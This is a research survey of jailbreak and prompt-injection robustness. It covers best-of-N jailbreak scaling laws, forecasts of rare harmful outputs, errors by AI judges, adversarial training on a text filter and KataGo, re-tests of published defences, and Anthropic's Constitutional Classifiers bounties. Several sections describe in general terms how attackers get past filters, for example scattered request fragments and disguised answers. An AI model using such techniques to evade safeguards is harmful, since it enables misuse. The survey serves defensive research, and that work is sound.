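In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported a power law for an attack they called best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends a model many randomly altered versions of the same request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained where the power law came from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalysed the data on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over requests followed a power law on most models. They found the same combination outside jailbreaking, when language models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems.

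They also proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). In the Beta example, the density near zero behaves like p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5. For one model in the data, Meta's Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

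The law can be used to forecast success rates. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 tries on each of 159 HarmBench requests, fitted a Beta distribution and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their preferred version multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries by (100/1,000)^α. If 20% were unbroken after 100 tries and α were 0.4, about 8% should remain unbroken after 1,000.

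The Beta method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method, which plugs each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempts formula, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns zero chance of success to any request for which the first 100 tries all failed. In one test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the attack eventually succeeded on 92.6% of requests, while the Beta method forecast 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

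Nine of the twelve Beta forecasts were too low, perhaps because the unbroken share falls faster than a power law in long attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it does. Biroli added random noise to 400 harmful requests and tried each one up to 10,000 times. Under a power law the exponent would stay constant, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, it rose from 0.33 at around 30 tries to 0.89 at around 3,000.

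Biroli instead uses a bell curve on the logarithmic scale of p, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than the Beta distribution. Bishop and Bloomfield favoured the same shape for the failure rates of software bugs. On the 7B model, forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 tries were typically off by a factor of 1.2 with Biroli's curve and 1.9 with a Beta distribution, both fitted using 100 altered versions of each request. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will understate what an attacker can achieve with many more tries.

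Both curves assume that every request can succeed. A request that has failed 10,000 times might have a p of one in 100,000 or of exactly zero, and 10,000 tries are too few to distinguish the two. If some requests have p = 0, the unbroken share will eventually stop falling.

### When even the hardest requests give way

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding specially crafted text to each request can change an attacker's progress over repeated attempts from polynomial, as in a power law, to exponential. They call adding such text prompt injection, but here it counts as a jailbreak because the text comes from the user.

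Their explanation concerns the bottom end of the distribution of p. If m is the lowest chance of success per try on any request, then for large k

U(k) ≈ C·k^(−ν)·(1 − m)^k,

where C and ν depend on how many requests lie near that minimum. If some requests have p as close to zero as one likes, then m = 0, the last factor is always 1 and a power law remains. If even the hardest request has some fixed chance of breaking, the last factor eventually dominates and the unbroken share falls exponentially.

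A change that has little effect on the first try can therefore have a large effect after many tries. Suppose that an attack on the Beta(0.5, 1) requests gives every try an additional, independent 5% chance of success. The average success rate on the first try rises only from 33% to 37%. But the share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries falls from 8.8% to about 0.05%, because it is multiplied by 0.95^100.

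Halder and colleagues observed a larger shift in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without the crafted text, the model almost never gave a harmful answer to most requests. With it, even the hardest requests succeeded on about 10% of tries, and at that rate fewer than 3 in 100,000 would fail on all 100 of 100 tries. Results for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. The paper calls this model GPT-Turbo-4.5, but that name is not in its list of the frontier models tested.

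Biroli suspects that the exponential part comes from using too few requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once that is practically the only one left, the curve must fall exponentially whatever the underlying law. In his test of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 400 requests, the exponential fall began after about 100 tries, and it began later when he included more requests. But he used random noise rather than crafted text, so his data don't refute the earlier result. Repeating the crafted attacks with several thousand requests would help, because the exponential part should start later if it is an artefact of the small sample.

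### Rankings that change with the number of tries

The attack that succeeds most often on one try may not be the best one for someone who can make a hundred. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, prompts from a model trained to write jailbreaks succeeded more often on the first try than random changes to a request's letters. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker. The trained attacker did well on the easier requests, but more requests were nearly impossible for it than for the random changes.

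The ranking of models can also change as attempts multiply. The next table applies the repeated-attempts formula to the bell curves that Biroli fitted to three small models from 2024.

| Model | Requests broken after 1 try | Requests broken after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 5% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5% | 63% |

At one try, Llama looks about four times as vulnerable as the smaller Qwen model, but after 100 tries, more of its requests have resisted every attempt. Some requests succeed very easily on Llama and others are very hard to get through, while on the smaller Qwen model they are all roughly equally difficult. The two Qwen models look equally safe at one try, but after 100 tries, about 37% of requests have still not succeeded on the larger model, compared with about 3% on the smaller one.

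These figures show how the curves can cross, but not which model is safer in practice. Biroli adjusted the noise strength for each model so that a typical request would get a harmful answer on roughly 1% to 5% of tries, and his main judge of harmful answers made many mistakes. He didn't test frontier models, because he lacked the computing power and their terms of service forbid such attacks.

Adversarial training could produce the same kind of crossing. If it stopped most attacks on easy requests but made the hardest requests slightly easier to attack, attacks would succeed less often with one try but might succeed more often with a thousand. A developer comparing a model before and after training should therefore report the attack success rate at several numbers of tries.

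### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A model that answers millions of queries may fail in ways that a test of a thousand does not reveal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from the test queries. Here the attempts are different queries, not repetitions of one.

1. Draw a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
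2. Estimate each query's chance p of producing a bad output. This can be done by sampling many answers, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular bad answer.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest values of p.
4. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high against the score. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
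5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score there gives the highest p to expect among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions take the same simple form. The line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst produces a bad answer once in a million tries (10^(−6)) and the worst once in 10,000 (10^(−4)). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a query ten times as rare. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold rise in rarity, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries, which is a 0.2% chance of a bad answer, and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which is a 1.7% chance. A developer who saw no bad answer in testing should then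 expect that, among 100,000 queries, one will fail about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Anthropic's Claude write the requests, and mostly used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast results for 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled requests, not only the top ten. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

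| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a bad output on any query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level of risk | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad output overall, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

For the highest chance on any query, 72% of the top-ten forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts of the misuse risk for 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were that close 86% of the time. The average error is much larger than these shares suggest because some forecasts failed badly. If 72% were off by at most a factor of ten and the average was a factor of 50, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

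Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a forecast that was off by a large factor was often off by only a small absolute amount. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of these forecasts, and the bell curve underestimated it in 72%. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, though a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

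The method assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not try it against adaptive attackers. A developer can use it to estimate how much worse a known kind of attack becomes when people try it 100 times as often. But an attacker who studies the refusals and invents a new strategy draws from a different set of queries, and the ten worst test queries may be of little use for predicting the results.

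### When the judge is wrong

Testers can't read millions of answers, so they usually rely on a judge, another AI model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. About 99% of the flagged answers are then false alarms. Even if the model never gave a harmful answer, the judge would wrongly flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests after 100 tries at each, assuming its mistakes are independent.

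False alarms can also distort the shape of the curve. If the judge flags 1% of harmless answers, every request will appear to have a p of at least 1%. Under Halder and colleagues' formula, the measured curve will then turn exponential even if the true curve is a power law. They used a small language model as their judge, so false alarms may account for part of the 10% minimum they observed under attack. They avoided a cruder method, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase, because it treats nonsense as a successful attack.

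Biroli measured the problem by giving the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier. He then labelled 500 of the answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| Judge | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that were harmful | Requests never broken in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 0 of 400 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% | 5 of 400 |
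| Both agree | 0.1% | 88% | 39 of 400 |

Granite, the judge, eventually counted the attack as successful on every request. But among the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. The measured rate for these requests therefore reflects Granite's errors more than the model's behavior. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests, enough to make the attack appear to succeed on most of the requests within 100 tries.

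The judges also missed harmful answers. Of 96 answers that neither had flagged, 3 were harmful. Neither judge flagged about 3.8 million of the 4 million answers, so at that rate they missed roughly 119,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 that at least one judge caught. The estimate rests on only three answers, but even at the low end of its 95% confidence interval, the judges missed more than half of the harmful answers. By this estimate, about 3.7% of all answers were harmful, so Granite's 4.4% may be nearly right overall even though most of its individual flags were wrong.

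The measured success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the model. When Feng and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random changes to the text, the success rate after 1,000 tries was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under another.

Testers can remove false alarms by reading every flagged answer, which is manageable when few are flagged. Finding the harmful answers that were missed takes far more work, because testers have to read a random sample of the answers that no judge flagged. If one in 10,000 of those is harmful, they have to read about 10,000 to find one.

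## Early experiments in repeated adversarial training: a text filter and a Go program

In 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to train a text filter so thoroughly that nobody could find a sentence it wrongly let through. The researchers attacked the filter, retrained it on the attacks that worked and measured how long the next successful attack took (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022).

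The system had to continue a story without introducing an injury. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was too high. The classifier failed when it let through a sentence that did introduce one. Redwood chose injuries because people can recognise them fairly easily without special training.

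1. Contractors labelled 166,210 story excerpts with continuations, and the researchers trained a first classifier on them.
2. Contractors wrote injurious continuations by hand, and could submit any that the classifier rated as less than 5% likely to be injurious. This added 1,492 training examples.
3. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
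4. Contractors rewrote excerpts using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

After each round of attacks, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. Each time, they removed as many ordinary excerpts as they had added examples, so a later classifier could not do better just by having more data.

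| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious continuations missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected in ordinary text | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Training shrank the tail, as measured by adaptive attackers with a fixed amount of time. In the main experiment, contractors spent about equal time on each classifier without knowing which one they were attacking, and they had a whole day to learn its weaknesses. They found about half as many failures per hour in the final classifier as in the first. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training had missed most of the remaining weaknesses rather than caused them.

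The improvement was still small in absolute terms. Redwood estimated that finding a failure in the first classifier cost about $8, so doubling the time would raise the cost to only about $16. The contractors also attacked the classifier with the same methods that had produced its training examples. Training on some methods did help somewhat against another, since attacks with the tool took longer even against classifiers trained only on the handwritten examples and paraphrases. But nobody tested the final classifier with a method that hadn't contributed to its training data.

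### Why the failures on ordinary text did not fall

The classifier missed so few injuries in ordinary text that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. If training had halved the true miss rate, the researchers would have expected one miss instead of two, but would still have seen two or more about a quarter of the time. Misses were rare because Redwood had set a very strict threshold, discarding any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. This threshold also caused the system to reject a quarter of the harmless sentences.

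The two measures also concern different kinds of text. Contractors searched for odd wordings that would fool the classifier, and a model continuing fan fiction would seldom produce such wordings by accident. Training on these wordings can make the classifier harder to attack without changing how it performs in ordinary use.

Redwood's researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of their results. The paper had reported that the remaining failures seemed less serious, based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence that described a sudden, violent death. The final classifier rated the sentence as 0.10% likely to be injurious.

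The team also suspected that much of the measured gain was superficial. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples rather than become better at detecting injuries. The team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing a few simple tricks. Most of the examples were also borderline, because the instructions rewarded a low score rather than a serious injury. The team therefore took the result as evidence that adversarial training is hard to make work, not as proof that it fails.

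### A Go program that loses to weak players

The rules of Go decide who has won, so there are no disputes about borderline cases. Players take turns placing stones on a board, capture enemy stones by surrounding them and try to control the most territory. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it, using about 10% of the computing that went into training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

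The attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo did not detect the threat to the ring until the attacker had surrounded and captured it. A human can easily avoid this by capturing the small group first. Examining more positions helped KataGo only a little. It lost 97% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move and 72% when it examined 10 million.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They played each defended program against old attackers and against new ones trained to beat that version. The new attackers trained by playing against a frozen copy of the program, with access to its evaluation of any position but not to its internal settings.

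KataGo's developer had already started on one of the defences. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and from December 2022 a small share of these games, at first 0.08%, began from positions with a dangerous ring. A year later, the original attacker could no longer win, but a newly trained one won 65% of its games. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacker's games to the training, and by May that attacker's win rate had fallen to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of its games.

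Their second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were against itself.

| Version of KataGo | Win rate of an attacker it had trained against | Win rate of a newly trained attacker | New attacker's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
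|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | – | 97% | 10% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 0% | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 3% | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | a few percent | 59% | 26% |

The new attackers' win rates come from games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The computing shares include the computing used for any earlier attacker that the new one built on.

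The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network works outwards from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against this program without having trained against it, and a retrained version won 78%. The type of network is therefore probably not the cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, because the games a program plays against itself may seldom include a dangerous ring.

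### Shrinking and shifting in Go

The last attacker had used far more computing than the original one, so win rates alone can't show whether the nine rounds shrank the tail. Tseng and colleagues measured computing in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. They also trained two attackers against the final KataGo without letting them practise on the versions in between.

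| Attacker | Total cost (GPU-days) | Opponent | Wins at 512 positions per move | Wins at 4,096 positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,223 | Undefended KataGo | – | 97% |
| New, from an early version of the original | 1,401 | KataGo after nine rounds | 81% | 4% |
| New, from the finished original | 2,434 | KataGo after nine rounds | 91% | 5% |
| Last attacker of the arms race | 7,337 | KataGo after nine rounds | – | 59% |

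When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, training clearly made it harder to beat. An attacker with roughly the original budget won one game in twenty, down from nearly every game, and one with more than three times that budget won 59%. At 512 positions, there was little sign of improvement. One new attacker learned to beat the retrained program at low search levels sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended one.

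Even the improvement at 4,096 positions is less certain than it appears. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked, and Tseng and colleagues warn that an attacker that seems stuck might do the same. The attacker that started from the finished original also trained for only 211 of its 2,434 GPU-days against the retrained program. An attacker that trained against that program for the full 2,434 GPU-days might do better.

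The first defence seems to have shifted the successful attacks more than it reduced them. Attackers, like defenders, can build on earlier work. The attacker that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days of new training because it started from an attacker that others had already trained.

Tseng and colleagues found one novel attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. It won 91% of games against KataGo searching 512 positions per move. Nearly all the other successful attackers used the ring again, with a different shape or different stones inside. A person who has learned to beat one version can almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo learned to handle each version it practised against but didn't learn to beat the ring in general. A tail of successful attacks can therefore persist even after training against a strategy, if the training teaches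 only particular examples of it.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much compute as retraining KataGo against them (5,114 GPU-days compared with 282). Tseng and colleagues conclude that faster ways of generating attacks would let a defender train against many more of them. The retraining also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The final program lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it had started from.

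### What does not carry over to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for defense because an attacker can make only legal moves, the program is already superhuman, and playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attacks. They infer that open-ended applications will probably be harder to protect. A language model has to resist attacks in any wording while still helping people who make similar but legitimate requests, and testers need a judge to decide whether an attack has succeeded.

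A language model may be easier to protect in some ways, though. KataGo learned only from Go positions, so nobody can explain the ring to it in words. A language model was trained on a lot of text about deception, and its developer can describe a strategy to it directly. That might help it learn a general idea from a few examples, but the Go experiments can't show whether it does. They also can't show what a large laboratory might achieve by training a model against an attacker that keeps learning, with far more computing power than the nine rounds used.

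### Re-testing published defences

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested language models more directly in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. They adapted their methods to each defence, and these included automated search, attacker models trained by trial and error, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the attacks.

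Three of the 12 relied on training against known attacks.

| Defence | Intended to stop | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% of cases tried |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |

Meta-SecAlign had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, succeeded 2% of the time. The re-test used the same benchmark with an adaptive search. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares this with image recognition, where training on attacks prepared in advance had also failed. There, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks against the model throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

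These results show that the original claims were wrong, but they don't show whether the defences were useless. The researchers gave attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that took. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times more computation might still have failed. To find out whether a defence had shrunk the tail, they would have needed to attack an undefended model with the same amount of computation.

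### The defenders' reply

Peng, Lian and colleagues later made that comparison for Meta-SecAlign in *SecOPD* (2026). Two of them had also worked on the original defence. The team started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B and trained a separate attacker model against each version, defended or undefended. An attack counted as successful if at least one of ten tries worked.

Meta-SecAlign's training cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%, but that of trained attackers only from 97.9% to 94.0%. The training changed which attacks work but barely reduced a trained attacker's ability to find one that does.

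Their new method, SecOPD, reduced the trained attacker's success rate to 9.0%. It changes how the model learns from an attack:

1. The model reads a document containing an injected instruction and writes a response.
2. A copy of the original model reads the same document without the injection and scores every word of that response.
3. Training makes words that suit the user's task more likely and words that follow the injection less likely.

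Meta-SecAlign instead learns from pairs of complete responses, one good and one bad, which makes it hard to learn from a response that does the user's task and also obeys the attacker. All the defences in the comparison used about 19,000 training examples built from the same public dataset, and SecOPD's injections were mostly simple instructions inserted into a document. SecOPD's success suggests that stronger training attacks aren't always necessary, and that Meta-SecAlign failed partly because it learned too little from the weak ones.

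The evidence that this protection extends to agents is much weaker. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign, but these attacks were fixed, and Meta-SecAlign had also done well against fixed attacks on that benchmark before the re-test broke it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, did test agents against the re-test's search attack. They include creators of Meta-SecAlign and one of the researchers who broke it. They accept that adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and blame its weak training attacks and flawed training objective. The objective penalises the model for moving too far from the undefended version, even on injected documents, where the undefended version behaves badly. SecPO instead compares the model with how the undefended version behaves on the same document with the injection removed.

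They combined this with adversarial training in which an automated search used up to 240 attempts to find a strong attack for each training example. With 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, the re-test's attack succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new model. The new training therefore shrank the tail for this attacker at that number of attempts. The new model performed about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of ordinary ability, so the training did not cause a loss of ability like the one seen in Go.

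An attacker's strength matters as much as whether it adapts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo with six adaptive attacks and found average success rates of only 12.5% and 5.0% on two small models. But its figures imply that the same attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time with no defence, so a low success rate in such a test may mean only that the attacks were weak.

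Developers have so far tested their own new defences, mainly against automated attackers. In one part of the re-test, automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. An independent contest with human attackers would therefore be a harder test of SecPO than the 800 automated attempts.

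## Jailbreak filters that are retrained and tested with bounties

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and add a filter, a separate and usually smaller model that checks prompts, answers or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A filter takes much less work to retrain, so a developer can update it every week.

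### Retraining a filter on its own labels

Whether weekly updates are enough depends on how fast attacks change. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Some of the jailbreaks came from a website where people shared them and voted on how well they worked, and the researchers sampled these day by day according to their popularity.

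A filter that learned only from the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then tried retraining it every week without any further help from people:

1. The filter labels the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless.
2. The researchers add the prompts to the training data with those labels, without checking them.
3. They train a new filter on the enlarged data.

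Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% when the filter was set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts by mistake. Having people label all the earlier prompts each week did no better.

Self-labelling worked because the popular jailbreaks changed gradually. A filter that recognises a new version by its familiar parts can label it correctly and learn the unfamiliar parts, which may help it recognise the next version. If nothing in an attack is familiar, the filter labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues accept that the method fails against completely new attacks, and built a separate monitor to look for them.

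The monitor starts from prompts that have drawn a harmful answer. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches the jailbreak to other requests that the model should refuse, and checks whether the model answers those too. It therefore detects a jailbreak by its effect and needs no earlier examples. It found some computer-generated attacks that the filter had missed. On the main data it did worse, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained filter. It also acts only after the model has answered, and a jailbreak that works for just one request would probably escape it. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

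The 0.3% miss rate comes from replaying jailbreaks from 2023, when nobody was trying to beat this filter, and the researchers explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt to it. Sampling by popularity also gives rare strategies little weight. If ten strategies each made up 0.03% of the jailbreaks and always got through, the filter would still miss only 0.3% as long as it blocked the rest. The experiment shows that a filter can keep up with the attacks most people copy, which is useful, but it doesn't test how well the filter handles rare ones.

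### Learning from a single example

An earlier benchmark, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), tested how much a defence can learn from very few attacks. Each defence received as little as one successful example of each of six published jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy as training data. The best of five defences, a retrained input filter, cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of what the researchers called out-of-distribution attacks by 93.6%.

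Those out-of-distribution attacks were variants of the same six strategies. For example, the researchers trained the filter on requests written in one kind of code and tested it on requests in another. Variants are harder to block than exact repeats of the training attacks, and a defence that searched for telltale patterns of text lost much more of its effect on them than the retrained filter did. But the researchers had trained the filter on an example of every strategy in the test, so none of the variants was a novel attack.

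A better way to test the filter on new strategies would be to train it on five of the six strategies, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each has been left out once. Even then, the six published strategies may resemble one another more than they resemble a strategy nobody has found yet.

Under the proposal, the developer is supposed to notice the first successful attacks and retrain the filter quickly, so the filter doesn't need to recognise new strategies in advance. Its protection therefore depends largely on how much an attacker gets before the retraining. If an attacker with a new strategy gets 200 harmful answers a day and the developer takes three days to notice and retrain, the attacker ends up with 600 answers, even if the new filter blocks the strategy completely. That may be too few for a large fraud but more than enough for someone who needs a dozen answers. Peng and colleagues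 also assume that the developer can recognise harmful answers afterwards, which is harder when the attacker has disguised them.

### How Constitutional Classifiers are trained

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, aim to block attacks before anyone has used them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trains them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
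2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, including combinations of several.
4. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes further attacks.
5. The company trains one filter on prompts and another on answers, adding many ordinary questions so that the filters learn what to let through.

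The answer filter updates its estimate of whether the answer is harmful with every token (a word or part of a word), and can stop a harmful answer before it is finished. Developers can adapt the filters to another subject by writing a new constitution, but the attacks in the training data still come from strategies that somebody has described.

### The first bounty

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype filter that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 of them were active. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The top prize was $15,000,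 and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that standard, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but this may be too high because it is based on usage logs and the participants' own accounts.

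Many of the best reports exploited the scoring more than they defeated the filter. Some participants rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points for their length. One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let the model output up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harm.

The focus on universal jailbreaks is based on the assumption that the dangerous attacker is a beginner, who needs reliable help with many steps of making a weapon and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly what the best participant achieved, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation only as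 an illustration. It doesn't account for an attacker who retries the failed steps or looks for those answers elsewhere. An expert who needs help with just one step also doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

### What the first filters cost

The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The bounty therefore showed that a filter can be very hard to beat if it is also allowed to block almost half of what people ask.

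Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, for chemical weapons only. On 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and less than 5% of the time with them. The guarded model also refused more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from one stage of the training, some of them entirely new. This is better evidence on novel attacks than the tests on variants in *Rapid Response*, but Anthropic prepared the attacks in advance, so no attacker could react to the refusals.

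### Later versions under attack

People soon found ways past filters of this type. Some attacks scattered pieces of the request through the prompt for the model to put together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the prompt could understand it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack of this kind and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive much worse help. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could weaken the model's abilities less.

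Anthropic responded with a filter that judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it. This filter was harder to beat but took 50% more compute to run, so the company then made it more efficient. In the final version, a probe checks every conversation with almost no extra compute. The probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% of conversations to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe and the larger filter make different mistakes.

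The company offered bounties for beating each version. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
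| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

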